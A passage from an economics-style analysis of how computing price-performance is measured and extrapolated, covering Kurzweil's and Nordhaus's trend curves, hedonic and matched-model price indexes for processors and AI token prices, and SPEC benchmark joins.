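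However, a record depends on how many machines the compiler looked at. Suppose the machines on sale at a given date vary in price-performance with a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude. The best of three machines would be about 0.4 orders of magnitude above average, and the best of 100 about 1.25 above it. If a compiler knows of three machines from an early decade and 100 from a later one, the frontier rises almost sevenfold even without any progress. This increase is tiny compared with the total gain over a century, but larger than the improvement from 1850 to 1945 at Nordhaus's prewar rate.

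Errors also affect records more than averages, because a machine with an overstated speed or an understated price is more likely to look like a record. A machine that looked three times better than it was would hold the record for about 180 years at Nordhaus's prewar rate of improvement, but for two and a half years at his rate for 1945 to 1955.

The recent points for AI chips on Jurvetson's chart use 8-bit performance, while the older machines worked with longer numbers. The last point is a prediction of how a chip from Mythic could perform in 2026 if the company moved from an old manufacturing process to a newer one. Mythic makes analog AI chips, and Jurvetson has invested in it.

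The stated total gain rose from 10¹⁹ in his 125-year version to 10²¹ in the 128-year version, a hundredfold increase. Three years of annual doubling would account for only a factor of eight, so the rest must come from rounding or from changes in what the points represent.

### How two straight lines become a curve

A fitted curve can show steady acceleration even when the growth rate in the data changed only once. Suppose a series gains 0.003 orders of magnitude a year from 1850 to 1944 and 0.2 a year from 1944 to 2006, which are close to the rates Nordhaus found for his two eras. Each part is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and after 1944 the doubling time stays at 1.5 years.

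Now fit a quadratic, log₁₀ *y* = *a* + *bt* + *ct*², to one observation a year by least squares. The growth rate of the fitted curve is *b* + 2*ct*, so it changes by 2*c* every year. A straight line adds nothing to *c*, which means that any acceleration comes from the change in slope at the join. Suppose the series is *T* years long and its slope rises by *d* at the join. Let *u* be the position of the join on a scale from −1 at the start of the series to +1 at the end. Then, to a close approximation:

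2*c* = (15/8) × (*d*/*T*) × (1 − *u*²)²

The apparent acceleration is positive whenever the second line is steeper than the first. Here *d* is 0.197, *T* is 156 and *u* is 0.205, so the fitted growth rate, in orders of magnitude per year, rises by 0.0022 each year. Starting the same series in 1900 changes *T* to 106 and *u* to −0.170, which raises the apparent acceleration by 50 percent, to 0.0033.

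| Year | Doubling time in the made-up series | Quadratic fitted from 1850 | Quadratic fitted from 1900 | Kurzweil's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 1975 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 2006 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 2026 (extrapolated) | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

The curve fitted from 1900 closely matches Kurzweil's doubling times, although the series behind it accelerates only once, in 1944. The error becomes large when someone extends the curve. From 2006 to 2036, the series would gain 6 orders of magnitude at its actual rate, but the curve predicts 10.5.

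The quadratic fitted from 1850 explains 97 percent of the variance in the logarithms, compared with 71 percent for a straight line, so a good statistical fit does not reveal the problem. The shape of the curve is a better warning sign, because it falls until 1895, which would mean that computing became more expensive for 45 years.

This does not prove that Kurzweil's acceleration is an artefact, because noisy data from a smoothly steepening curve can also look like two straight lines. His chart also shows more growth in the early years than the made-up series does. Doubling every three years from 1910 to 1950 multiplies price-performance by about 10,000, while Nordhaus's rates imply a factor of about 12 over the same years. Kurzweil and Nordhaus disagree about the price-performance of the machines themselves, and choosing a different curve cannot settle that.

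Growth after 1945 partly fits a smoothly accelerating curve. In Nordhaus's data, growth was faster from 1985 to 2006 than in any earlier period, but it had slowed over the previous three decades.

### Tuomi's objection

The argument over curves overlaps with an older one about whether computing has followed an exponential trend at all. Tuomi's *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002) reviewed the many versions of Moore's Law and the evidence for each. Gordon Moore's original claim was about the number of components on a chip that is cheap to make. Tuomi observed that later writers had stretched it to cover processor performance, the economics of computing and even social development, often far beyond Moore's assumptions.

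Kurzweil replied by comparing two computers he had used. The one he used at MIT in 1967 ran at a quarter of a MIPS and cost several million dollars, while one he had bought recently ran at 1,000 MIPS and cost $2,000. He wrote that if Tuomi were right, these machines "never really existed", and accused him of trying to prove that information technology was "flat (i.e., linear)".

MIRI points out that Tuomi had not said the trend was linear. Tuomi used "exponential" in the strict sense of a constant growth rate, while Kurzweil used it loosely for very fast growth. Kurzweil's example, which compares two machines, shows only very fast growth. If the first machine cost $3 million and the second dates from 2003, performance per dollar rose about 6 million-fold in 36 years, an average of one doubling every 1.6 years. Two points are enough to calculate an average rate, but not to tell whether the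 rate was constant, rising or irregular. Tuomi's objection to the strict claim also applies to critics of Kurzweil who assume one fixed doubling time.

### Statistical tests of the shape

In a 2006 study, Koh and Magee assembled long time series for six measures of information technology: storage, data transmission and calculation speed, each in absolute terms and per dollar. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each, which assumes a constant growth rate.

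Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, tested that assumption on the same data. Five of the six series go back to the nineteenth century. Like Koh and Magee, they kept only data points that set a new record, partly because the compilation was incomplete and a series of records does not require data on every machine. They adjusted prices for inflation with a general price index.

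Their main model has one parameter, λ, that controls the shape of the trend:

*y*(*t*) = (1 + λ(α + β*t*))^(1/λ)

As λ approaches zero, this becomes an ordinary exponential. If λ is negative, the doubling time shrinks each year by 0.693 times the size of λ, until it reaches zero and the model predicts infinite performance. The model also allows for correlated errors in nearby years, so a run of good machines is not treated as independent evidence.

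λ was negative and statistically significant in all six series, so the researchers rejected a single exponential. They do not take the infinite endpoint literally, and its estimated dates are too uncertain to use. But infinite performance is physically impossible, so a trend of this form would have to break down at some point.

They then compared the λ model with a double exponential and with two exponentials joined at a date estimated from the data. They scored the models using the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. The two-piece model scored better than the λ model in five of the six series, and the double exponential scored worse than the λ model in four, but all the differences were too small to show which model was best.

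The test can therefore distinguish a constant growth rate from a changing one, but not Nordhaus's break from Kurzweil's curve. The fitted curves nearly coincide within the data and diverge widely after it, so a forecaster who chooses one is relying on something other than the fit.

Nagy and colleagues are wary of the two-piece model even though it scores well, because if the trend can change once, it can change again. They also quote Jurvetson's warning that people can tell any story they like by choosing where to divide the series. Estimating the date from the data removes some of that freedom, but it also makes a break easier to find by chance, since the method searches every possible date. An ordinary significance test does not account for this search, so the reported p-values for the two-piece model may be too small.

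### Testing forecasts on later years

A model can fit past data very well and still forecast badly. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, therefore made forecasts using only the data available at earlier dates and compared them with what happened. They made 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead, for 53 technologies whose costs had fallen significantly, most of them chemicals. Each forecast used the previous five yearly changes in cost.

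Their model is a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm of cost changes by an average amount plus a random shock, and later years do not undo the shock. With *m* past changes to estimate the average, the variance of a forecast τ years ahead grows in proportion to

τ + τ²/*m*

The first term comes from new shocks that build up over time. The second comes from error in the estimated trend, and it dominates when the horizon is longer than the record used to make the forecast. Matching the observed errors also required letting shocks in successive years be positively correlated, which roughly doubled the predicted squared error.

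Their data cover computing only through components. Transistor costs fell at a log rate of 50 percent a year, with shocks of 24 percentage points. Applying their full formula to the 37 yearly changes in the transistor data gives a median forecast of a 150-fold fall over ten years, with a 95 percent range from 15-fold to about 1,500-fold. A cost threshold forecast to be ten years away could therefore arrive four to five years early or late, even if the underlying trend never changed.

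The same numbers allow a rough check on whether chance could have produced Kurzweil's acceleration. If price-performance had followed one constant trend throughout the twentieth century, with shocks as large and as correlated as those for transistors, the gains in the two halves of the century would typically differ by 1.4 orders of magnitude. In Kurzweil's formula they differ by 4.3, about three times as much. So if his early data points are roughly right, the growth rate probably did change, as Nagy and colleagues also found.

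The forecasting tests do not support endless acceleration, though. At horizons beyond 11 years, technologies tended to improve more slowly than forecasts based on their past trends, whereas acceleration would have made them improve faster. This evidence is thin, because few series are long enough and most are not about computing. In a footnote citing Nordhaus and Nagy, Farmer and Lafond suggest that a simple exponential may be a reasonable approximation only over 50 years or less.

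Their method also does not show whether time or production drives the improvement. Under Wright's law, cost falls with cumulative production, much as Kurzweil's model ties progress to accumulated computation. If production grows exponentially, Wright's law and a steady trend over time make the same predictions. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared the two on past data and found that Wright's law forecast only slightly better. The two methods' errors usually had the same sign and a similar size. The comparison therefore gives little support to forecasts of faster growth based on surging spending on AI chips.

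### A thousandfold gain by 2030

*Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, applies Kurzweil's curve to the current decade. Recent studies had found doubling times of two to three years. The author argues that these studies cover only the GPU era, which is one S-curve nearing its end, and that a forecast should follow the longer trend. The author fitted a curve to Kurzweil's chart by eye and found a doubling time of 0.93 years in 2023. On this curve, the author expects price-performance to rise by closer to 1,000 times by 2030, compared with 10 times on an ordinary exponential.

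The figure of 1,000 is higher than the stated doubling time supports. Doubling every 0.93 years for seven years gives a factor of 184, and Kurzweil's formula, in which the doubling time keeps shrinking, gives 260. A thousandfold gain would require an average doubling time of 0.70 years. In the comments, the author described the number as a rough reading of the chart and put the lower limit at 100, which is still ten times the exponential forecast.

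The post also claims that the trend continued to 2023, based on one new point, the AMD RX 7600 graphics card, which offers 21.4 trillion operations a second for $270. That is 7.9 × 10¹³ operations a second per $1,000. Kurzweil's 2001 formula gives 1.1 × 10¹⁶ for 2023, about 135 times as much. The formula's values had passed the card's level by 2016, which puts the card seven years behind.

Kurzweil writes that his values from 2000 onwards assume a simpler kind of calculation for imitating the brain, which he expected to be at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary computing. This could account for most of the gap, since allowing the full factor of 100 would put the card almost on the curve. But the formula has no jump in 2000, and its value for that year is close to what an ordinary computer delivered. Nordhaus's typical machine of 2001 performed 1.8 billion instructions a second per $1,000,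 compared with 4.5 billion in the formula. Kurzweil's forecast was either nearly right or seven years early, depending on whether the allowance applies.

The units of the new points are also unclear. The post's text gives the AMD card's speed in single precision, which uses 32 bits per number, but its table labels almost the same figure FP8, which uses 8 bits. For Nvidia's H100, the table lists 6.5 × 10¹³ operations a second per $1,000 in FP16 and 1.3 × 10¹⁴ in FP8. Choosing the FP8 figure over the FP16 one doubles the value for the same chip at the same price, which equals almost a year of progress on the post's curve.

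A commenter found a larger discrepancy for another Nvidia card, the RTX 4090. The table lists 83 trillion FP8 operations a second, which is the speed of the card's general-purpose units. Its specialised matrix units reach 661 trillion, or 1,321 trillion if the task allows the chip to skip half the numbers. The card's listed speed can therefore vary sixteenfold at the same price, depending on which figure is used. That difference is equivalent to nearly four years on the post's curve.

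Other commenters objected that transistors cannot become smaller than atoms and that erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy. The author answered that price-performance can also improve through lower prices, because large-scale production makes manufacturing cheaper. Lower profit margins could help too, but only to a limited extent, because a company can eliminate its margin only once. Nvidia had revenue of $61 billion and a cost of sales of $17 billion in the year to January 2024, so selling everything at cost would have cut its prices by a factor of 3.6.

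Nordhaus's postwar rates contradict the post's strongest historical claim, that exponential forecasts over a decade would have been consistently too low at any time in the past century. Extending each period's rate to the next gives five forecasts between 1955 and 2006. Four would have been too high, and the one for 1985 to 1995 would have been far too low. An exponential forecast from before 1945 would also have missed badly. Growth is sometimes much faster than forecast, but the record does not show this happening every decade.

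Since 2023, the performance per dollar of purchased chips has grown at a rate closer to the slower forecast. Epoch AI's index of performance per dollar rose by a factor of about 2.5 from early 2023 to late 2025. Over the same period, a path to a tenfold gain by 2030 implies a factor of 2.5, while doubling every 0.93 years implies nearly 8. Epoch AI's index is a spending-weighted average, so it can lag behind the best chip on sale. It also doesn't count a shorter number format alone as an improvement, whereas Jurvetson's chart does.

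## How price statisticians adjust computers for quality

A statistical agency's choice of price index for computers affects measured investment and output, so economists have argued for decades about how to build one. Applied to Intel's price lists for desktop chips between 2009 and 2013, their methods give annual price falls ranging from 6 to 42 percent.

### Following each product's price

As the Bureau of Labor Statistics notes, price change is easy to measure for a product that stays on sale unchanged, because it is the new price divided by the old one. A matched-model index averages these ratios, often with a geometric mean, and leaves out any product on sale in only one of the two periods.

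Suppose a company launches two chips every year, one at $100 and one at $200. Each is twice as fast as the chip launched at the same price a year earlier. Every chip stays on sale for two years at its launch price.

| Chip on sale | Speed in year 1 | Speed in year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $100, launched the year before | 1 | 2 |
| $100, new | 2 | 4 |
| $200, launched the year before | 2 | 4 |
| $200, new | 4 | 8 |

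Only the two chips launched in year 1 are on sale in both years, and their prices stay the same, so the matched-model index does not change. The same thing happens every year. After a decade the index is still at its starting value, although $100 buys a chip about 1,000 times as fast as it did at the start.

*Hedonic Price Indexes under Static Pricing* (Adams and Sawyer, 2024) describes an Intel processor, the i5-6400, that went on sale in 2015 for $182. Its faster replacement, the i5-7400, arrived in 2017 at the same price. Between early 2009 and late 2019, the average score of Intel's $200 to $299 chips on PassMark, a commercial benchmark, rose from 3,484 to 11,221. A strict matched-model index records none of this improvement if no chip changes price while it is on sale.

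The method works better when sellers cut the price of old products as new ones arrive. If the company in the example halved each chip's price in its second year, the index would fall by 50 percent a year, in line with the improvement in new chips. Gordon (1990), in *Computer Processors and Peripherals*, gives two reasons why recorded prices may not fall this way. Sellers may discount old models but report the list price, or they may keep the price the same and let sales dwindle as customers slowly switch to new models.

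### Estimating what buyers pay for performance

The regression behind a hedonic index estimates how much more buyers pay for better models. In its simplest form, for two adjacent years, it is

ln *p* = α + β ln *x* + δ*D* + error

where *p* is a model's price, *x* is its performance, and *D* is 0 in the first year and 1 in the second. The coefficient β compares models on sale in the same year. If β is 1, a chip that is twice as fast costs twice as much. The coefficient δ is the change in log price at constant performance, so the index changes by a factor of e^δ from one year to the next.

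With least squares, δ has a simple form:

δ = change in average ln *p* − β × change in average ln *x*

In the example, average log price does not change and average log performance rises by ln 2, or 0.693. A regression on newly launched chips alone gives β = 1, because the $200 chip is always twice as fast as the $100 one. δ is therefore −0.693, which means the quality-adjusted price falls by 50 percent a year.

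A regression on all four chips gives β = 0.5, and the fall is only 29 percent. The fall is smaller because each year's data include two chips at the same price, one twice as fast as the other, which makes speed look less valuable. The regression also counts old and new chips equally, even though few buyers would want a chip half as fast for the same money. The choice of chips therefore changes the result substantially, even when the method stays the same.

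Economists must decide how many years to put in one regression. Using a long period means assuming that β stayed constant, while a pair of adjacent years may contain too few models for a reliable estimate. Gordon started with three-year periods and combined them when statistical tests found no change in the coefficients. An alternative, the imputation method, uses the regression to estimate what each machine would have cost in another year. Gordon also used these estimates to drop overpriced machines, in most cases those that cost at least twice the estimate. They made up less than 10 percent of the data.

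### From Chow's mainframes to the national accounts

Triplett credits a study by the economist Zvi Griliches with setting off the modern literature on hedonic methods. The first official US index to use them covered new houses. For computers, Gregory Chow's 1967 study of mainframes, which Berndt and Griliches call a classic, was the starting point. According to Nordhaus, Chow covered 1955 to 1965 and measured performance with three variables. In the usual logarithmic form, a regression on those variables is

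ln(rent) = α + β₁ ln(multiplication time) + β₂ ln(memory) + β₃ ln(access time) + a dummy for each year

Access time is how long the machine takes to retrieve data from memory. Chow used rents because customers could rent mainframes as well as buy them. Using rents probably made little difference to the trend, since Gordon found in a separate dataset that the purchase price of almost every machine was 40 to 60 times its monthly rent, with no clear drift over time.

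Gordon extended the hedonic approach to 1951–1984, measuring quality mainly by memory size and memory speed. The resulting index for mainframes and minicomputers fell at a log rate of 21.8 percent a year, or about 1,300-fold in total. Gordon also used Kenneth Knight's performance formula to compare two IBM machines, from 1954 and 1979. Performance per dollar rose at a log rate of 36.9 percent a year between them. The performance-based measure therefore improved much faster than the hedonic index, though two machines cannot establish a trend and Knight's formula weights memory heavily.

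Official statistics adopted these methods slowly. Until December 1985, the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the US national accounts, assumed that computer prices never changed. It then introduced a hedonic index that went back to 1969 and kept the old assumption for earlier years. At Gordon's average rate, prices would have fallen about 50-fold between 1951 and 1969, but the accounts still showed no change over that period. The new index also left out minicomputers and personal computers. Mainframes made up 97 percent of US computer purchases by value in 1969 but only 46 percent in 1984, so the index covered a shrinking share of the market.

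### Intel's list prices after 2004

The Producer Price Index (PPI), a set of official US indexes of the prices that producers receive, used matched models for microprocessors until 2018. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel investigated why the microprocessor index had almost stopped falling while chips kept improving in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (2017).

They found that Intel had changed how it set its list prices. All the desktop chips it launched in 2000 and 2001 had a price cut within a year, compared with about 60 percent of those launched from 2004 to 2009 and about 20 percent of those from 2010 to 2012. After the change, as in the made-up example, improvements arrived mostly through new chips, which could not be compared with old ones in the matched-model index.

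Byrne and colleagues estimated hedonic indexes for 2000 to 2013, using SPEC benchmark scores for 177 chips. Their preferred version uses only prices from each chip's first year on sale. Intel may have given growing discounts on older chips without changing the list price. Its rebates to Dell reportedly came to $4.3 billion from 2003 to 2007. If Intel did charge list prices, few customers would have paid them for ageing chips. In both cases, including later prices would make the index fall too slowly.

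| Index | 2000–2004 | 2004–2009 | 2009–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official PPI | 48 | 26 | 6 |
| Hedonic, SPEC score, first-year prices | 42 | 46 | 42 |
| Hedonic, SPEC score, all prices | 40 | 42 | 27 |
| Hedonic, technical features, first-year prices | 41 | 18 | 14 |
| Hedonic, technical features, all prices | 41 | 25 | 12 |

*Average annual fall in microprocessor prices, in percent.*

The preferred index fell almost ninefold from 2009 to 2013, while the official index fell by less than a quarter. All five indexes agreed closely before 2004, when Intel still cut the prices of old chips. The change in Intel's pricing is therefore a convincing explanation for much of the later gap.

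The size of the official index's error is less certain. Replacing the SPEC score with technical features, such as clock speed and the number of processor cores, reduces the estimated price decline for 2009 to 2013 from 42 to 14 percent a year. Byrne and colleagues reject the lower figure because clock speeds stopped rising after 2004 while Intel improved its chips in other ways. Their regressions on technical features imply that chip quality did not improve from 2010 to 2013, although SPEC scores kept rising.

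The technical features explain slightly over 70 percent of the variation in prices, compared with about 45 percent for the SPEC score. Buyers may have been paying for things that a processor speed test leaves out, such as built-in graphics.

Byrne and colleagues also offer a check that needs no regression. The average list price of newly launched chips fell 11 percent a year from 2000 to 2013, so the price at constant quality must have fallen faster. But this average covers only chips with SPEC scores, and the mix of those chips may have shifted toward cheaper models. The average launch price of chips with scores fell from $511 in 2000–2004 to $210 in 2010–2013, while that of chips without scores fell only from $198 to $170.

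The preferred index is also easy to misread as a measure of computing per dollar. In the regressions for 2009 to 2013, β is about 2.6, so a chip that was 10 percent faster cost about 28 percent more. When β is not 1, the price of a given speed falls at a different rate than the speed available at a given price rises. The speed available at a given price rises at a log rate of −δ/β.

The published coefficients imply that chip speed at a fixed price grew 51 percent a year from 2000 to 2004, 28 percent from 2004 to 2009 and 23 percent from 2009 to 2013. Over the same years, the price of a fixed speed fell at a fairly steady rate. Buyers who could spread work over many slow, cheap chips would have benefited from that steady fall, provided the cost of extra servers did not cancel the savings, while buyers who needed one fast chip would have seen speed gains slow markedly.

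The Bureau of Labor Statistics switched to a hedonic method for desktop processors starting with its January 2018 data. According to its *PPI Introduces Hedonic Price Estimation for Integrated Microcircuits Indexes* (2018), the Bureau uses a statistical procedure to choose the technical features that best predict prices, but always keeps the PassMark score in the regression. In the first regression, the number of cores and threads (tasks a chip can run at once) had clear effects on price, while the PassMark score did not.

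That first regression estimated the quarterly price change at +0.7 percent with a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so it was consistent with anything from an 11 percent fall to a 13 percent rise. The agency later added a correction for converting log prices back to ordinary ones. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *PPI Modifies Hedonic Quality Adjustment for Microprocessors* (2024) lists notebook and server chips alongside desktop chips.

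Small samples also limit how sophisticated the official method can be. Adams and Sawyer simulated several hedonic formulas with data for the third and fourth quarters of 2017, when 79 chips stayed on sale at unchanged prices, 13 left the market and 12 entered it. The matched-model index showed no change, while the hedonic indexes fell by 1.7 to 2.1 percent. The simplest formula, which the PPI uses, had the smallest errors on samples of this size. A version with separate terms for entering and departing chips became more accurate only at around 500 observations. Adams and Sawyer add that there is no special reason to treat any one formula as the true one.

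### Official computer prices compared with Nordhaus's series

Nordhaus compared his performance-based index with the official ones. All the figures below are annual falls relative to general prices.

| Index | Period | Annual fall (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Official, computers and peripherals | 1969–2004 | 18.7 |
| Official, computers and peripherals | 1990–2004 | 17.8 |
| Official, personal computers (national accounts) | 1990–2004 | 28.6 |
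| Official, personal computers and workstations (PPI) | 1993–2004 | 31.2 |
| Official, semiconductors (PPI) | 1990–2004 | 50.5 |
| Nordhaus, computer power | 1969–2005 | 50.7 |
| Nordhaus, computer power | 1990–2002 | 57.5 |

If the long-run figures are log rates, the official index falls about 700-fold over 35 years and Nordhaus's falls about 51 million-fold. The two declines differ by a factor of 73,000, or nearly five orders of magnitude. A tenfold fall takes 12.3 years at the official rate and 4.5 years at Nordhaus's.

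The official figure is uncertain, because Nordhaus's text gives 23 percent for the same index and period. If that is the correct log rate, the gap shrinks to about 16,000-fold, or 4.2 orders of magnitude. The two numbers may describe the same trend, because if 18.7 percent is the ordinary annual fall in price, a dollar buys 23 percent more each year. The log rate would then be 20.7 percent and the gap 4.6 orders of magnitude.

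One of the two reasons Nordhaus gives for the gap is that official indexes priced a computer's components rather than its performance. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' regression for desktop computers, designed in 1999, included clock speed, memory, disk size and extras such as speakers, but no benchmark score. In Nordhaus's data, computer power grew about 10 percentage points a year faster than clock speed from 1938 to 2006, so relying on clock speed could account for a sizeable part of the gap. The effect varies over time, though. For Intel's chips from 2000 to 2004, Byrne and colleagues got almost the same price trend from technical features as from SPEC scores.

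The other reason, which Nordhaus considers more important, is that computers increasingly do more than compute. The prices of storage, software and other features have probably fallen more slowly than the price of computation. The amount of software included in a computer's price has also changed greatly. According to Gordon, IBM supplied about 6,000 lines of code with a computer in 1954 and over 5 million with its machines of the late 1960s. IBM began charging separately for some software and services in 1969.

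A rough calculation shows how much this second reason could explain. Nordhaus supposes that computation made up all of a computer's price in 1965 and a quarter of it in 2005. If the share fell steadily between those years, it averaged 62.5 percent. At that average share, a 48 percent annual fall in the price of computation would lower a price index for the whole computer by about 30 percent a year, even if nothing else in it became cheaper. That is close to the official rates of decline for personal computers, which cover only the later years, but well above the official long-run rate of 18.7 percent.

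Printers, disk drives and other peripherals may explain much of the remainder. From 1990 to 2004, the official index for computers and peripherals together fell 11 percentage points a year more slowly than the one for personal computers alone. The official index for semiconductors fell about as fast as Nordhaus's long-run series. The gap therefore comes partly from differences in what the prices cover, and better quality adjustment alone would not close it.

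### Matching the index to the question

A hedonic index suits the national accounts because it values each feature of a computer by what buyers pay for it. A faster processor counts for less if buyers care more about storage or graphics. However, the index can only value features included in the regression, and its rate of change can shift when buyers' tastes change, even if the pace of engineering progress stays the same.

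A performance-based index is more suitable for predicting how many operations a budget will buy, as long as its test resembles the intended work and its price includes everything needed to do that work. The official computer index also includes the prices of printers and software, while the processor's price alone omits the cost of the rest of the machine.

A matched-model index suits a customer who is tied to one product, such as a firm whose software works with only one AI model. It also works for a whole market if the prices of old products quickly fall to competitive levels. An analyst can test this by checking how often sellers change the prices of products already on sale. This frequency changed for Intel's chips, so a matched-model index that worked well in 2001 had become misleading by 2010.

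### Prices of AI services, 2025–2026

Companies that sell access to AI models usually charge by the token, a fragment of text that a model reads or writes. These prices depend on algorithms and profit margins as well as chips, so they don't directly measure the cost of computation. But they raise the same measurement problem, because improvements come mainly in new models priced similarly to old ones.

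Zhu collected 21,024 list prices for text and code models and combined 4,605 benchmark scores into one capability scale. From January 2025 to July 2026, the matched-model index fell at a log rate of 0.07 a year, or 7 percent. The main hedonic index fell at a log rate of 0.51 a year (95 percent interval 0.11 to 0.89), or about 40 percent. The average list price of the models on sale rose by 0.07 a year, so the whole hedonic decline comes from their greater capability.

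This decline happened in a few steps. February and September 2025 account for half of it, and Zhu attributes almost two-thirds of the September step to two models, GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini. The index did not fall in the first seven months of 2026, when its total change was +0.05, with an interval from −0.19 to +0.28.

The rate is also sensitive to the dates. Starting one month later lowers it to 0.43 a year, while adding August 2026, when the source of the price data changed, raises it to 0.73. Zhu warns against using a rate from such a short period as a forecast.

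The index weights every listing equally, regardless of how many people use it. Zhu could test the effect of this only for 56 models in 2025, where weighting by usage raised the rate of decline from 1.94 to 3.07 a year. That subset fell much faster than the full index, so the result suggests the direction of the effect but not its size for the whole market.

Each model's capability is an estimate, and how errors in these estimates are handled changes how fast the index falls. The main version draws 20 plausible values for each model's capability from the range that fits its benchmark scores. Because the draws are made without using prices, they weaken the estimated link between capability and price, and the index falls more slowly. A second version uses regression calibration, which pulls uncertain estimates toward the average for models that first appeared in the same month. A third treats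 each estimate as exact.

| Treatment of error | All ten linking benchmarks | Without six suspect benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible values | 0.51 (0.11 to 0.89) | 0.34 (−0.17 to 0.79) |
| Regression calibration | 0.75 (0.43 to 1.07) | 0.35 (−0.001 to 0.71) |
| Estimates taken as exact | 0.89 (0.59 to 1.19) | 0.38 (0.04 to 0.72) |

*Annual log fall in the quality-adjusted price per token, with 95 percent intervals.*

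Any extrapolation depends heavily on which rate between 0.34 and 0.89 it uses. A tenfold price fall would take 6.8 years at the slowest of these rates and 2.6 years at the fastest. At the matched-model rate, it would take more than 30 years. Studies that track the cheapest model to reach a fixed benchmark score usually find much faster falls, but they measure only the lowest prices instead of prices across the whole market.

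The right-hand column leaves out six of the ten benchmarks that link older models to newer ones. These six behaved differently for models released in different years, which can happen when test questions leak into training data. Removing them barely changes the ranking of models (rank correlation 0.998), but it cuts the rate from 0.89 to 0.38 if the capability estimates are treated as exact.

The rate can change this much because a hedonic index depends on the distances between models as well as their order. Suppose a $1 model and a $4 model score 0 and 1 on a capability scale. A year later, new models replace them at the same prices and score 0.5 and 1.5. One point of capability adds ln 4, or 1.39, to the log price, so a half-point gain at the same price counts as a 50 percent price fall.

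Suppose a different set of benchmarks puts the original models at 0 and 2 and their replacements at 0.5 and 2.5. All four models keep the same rank, but a point of capability is now worth only 0.69 in log price, so the same half-point gain means a fall of only 29 percent. If the new scale had doubled every distance, including the gain over time, the fall would still be 50 percent. Zhu's data also changed unevenly. Removing the suspect benchmarks cut the estimated price of a unit of capability by about half but hardly changed the measured gain in capability.

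A lower price per token also may not lower the price of a finished job, because newer models may use more tokens. Zhu multiplied each model's price by the number of tokens it needs for a fixed set of tasks, then adjusted for quality as before. One version of the index rose by 0.31 a year and another fell by 0.48, but neither change was statistically distinguishable from zero. The token counts all come from July or August 2026, and Zhu had to apply them to every earlier month. The data therefore do not show whether the quality-adjusted price of a completed task has fallen.

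## Processor benchmarks since 2000 and the weight given to GPUs

Nordhaus's series ends in 2006. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, extended it to 2022 by combining processor benchmarks with chip prices from the web. They wanted to know whether slower progress in computing could explain weak productivity growth since the mid-2000s. Because some computing moved during this period from ordinary processors (CPUs) to GPUs, which do many calculations in parallel, they had to decide how much weight to give GPUs. Price-performance after 2015 doubles every 21 years or every 3.6 years, depending on that weight.

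### Speed, rate and the joins between suites

Coyle and Hampton measure CPU performance with the SPEC suites of 2000, 2006 and 2017. Each suite tests integer (whole-number) and floating-point arithmetic separately, and each test has two versions. The speed version times one copy of each program, while the rate version runs many copies at once and measures how much work the machine finishes in a given time. In an example from SPEC, the reference machine runs one copy of a program in 1,592 seconds and a newer machine runs eight copies in 542 seconds. The newer machine's rate score is 8 × 1,592 / 542, or about 23.5.

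Robert Munafo's *The SPEC Benchmarks* illustrates the difference between speed and throughput with restaurant kitchens. Five chefs cannot cook one omelette faster than one chef can, but they can cook five in the time one chef takes to cook one. The distinction started to matter more around 2004. Until then, smaller transistors had used less power, a relationship known as Dennard scaling, so manufacturers could keep raising clock speeds. Afterwards they added more cores instead, which helps most with work that divides into separate tasks.

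To join the suites, Coyle and Hampton use conversion factors from Munafo's website. Most of these factors depend on a single machine. For example, a Cisco server scored 83 on the 2006 integer speed test and 9.86 on the 2017 one, so they multiply every 2017 score by 83 / 9.86, or 8.4.

For floating-point speed, one point on the 2006 suite equals 147 points on the 2000 suite, judging by a Sun workstation from 1995. Munafo notes that the figure is about 171 for a Fujitsu Siemens computer with a Pentium 4 processor. Using that figure instead would raise every later score by 16 percent. He advises treating converted scores as rough, and in one example widens a calculated ratio of 28 to a range of 15 to 60.

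One program in the 2006 suite, libquantum, makes the next join less reliable. In *A Detailed Historical and Statistical Analysis of the Influence of Hardware Artifacts*, Wang, Furman and colleagues (2024) found libquantum scores of around 10,000 on machines whose overall scores were below 85, because compilers could optimise the program's inner loop. The overall score is the geometric mean of the scores on 12 programs, so if eleven of them score 40 and libquantum scores 10,000, the overall score is 63 instead of 40.

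SPEC dropped libquantum in 2017. The Cisco server's score of 83 is close to 84.1, the highest integer speed score that Wang and colleagues list for the 2006 suite. If libquantum raised this server's score more than it raised the scores of typical machines, the conversion factor overstates the speed of every machine on the 2017 suite.

Wang and colleagues instead averaged the score ratios of all machines with results on both suites. Even so, a constant factor explained only 70 to 83 percent of the variation in the newer scores. They also found that 99.93 percent of speed results on the 2017 suite came from parallel runs. A 2017 speed score therefore measures both single-core speed and how well a machine divides up one task.

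Anyone extending the series past 2026 will need another join. SPEC released a new suite on 5 May 2026, and it stops accepting results from the 2017 suite six months after the announcement. For the last three of those months, SPEC requires anyone who submits a 2017 result to submit a 2026 result too. This should provide many machines with results on both suites, so the join need not rely on a single machine.

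### Prices and breakpoints

Coyle and Hampton averaged chip prices from three websites. One of these, PassMark, does not list launch prices, so they used archived copies of its price page from about the year each machine became available. For a machine with several chips, they multiplied the price of one chip by the number of chips. They adjusted for inflation with a general price index and, like Nordhaus, converted each price into a cost of use using fixed interest and depreciation rates.

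When Coyle and Hampton instead let the interest rate fall gradually from 10 to 3 percent, CPU costs after 2015 fell by an average of 2.0 points a year rather than 1.4, which shortens the doubling time from 21 to 15 years.

Because their series prices only the processor, they warn against comparing it directly with Nordhaus's.

They then fitted a spline, as Nordhaus did, with breakpoints in 2005 and 2015. They chose 2005 because Dennard scaling had recently ended, and 2015 because it divides the period into roughly equal parts.

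### Converting the published rates

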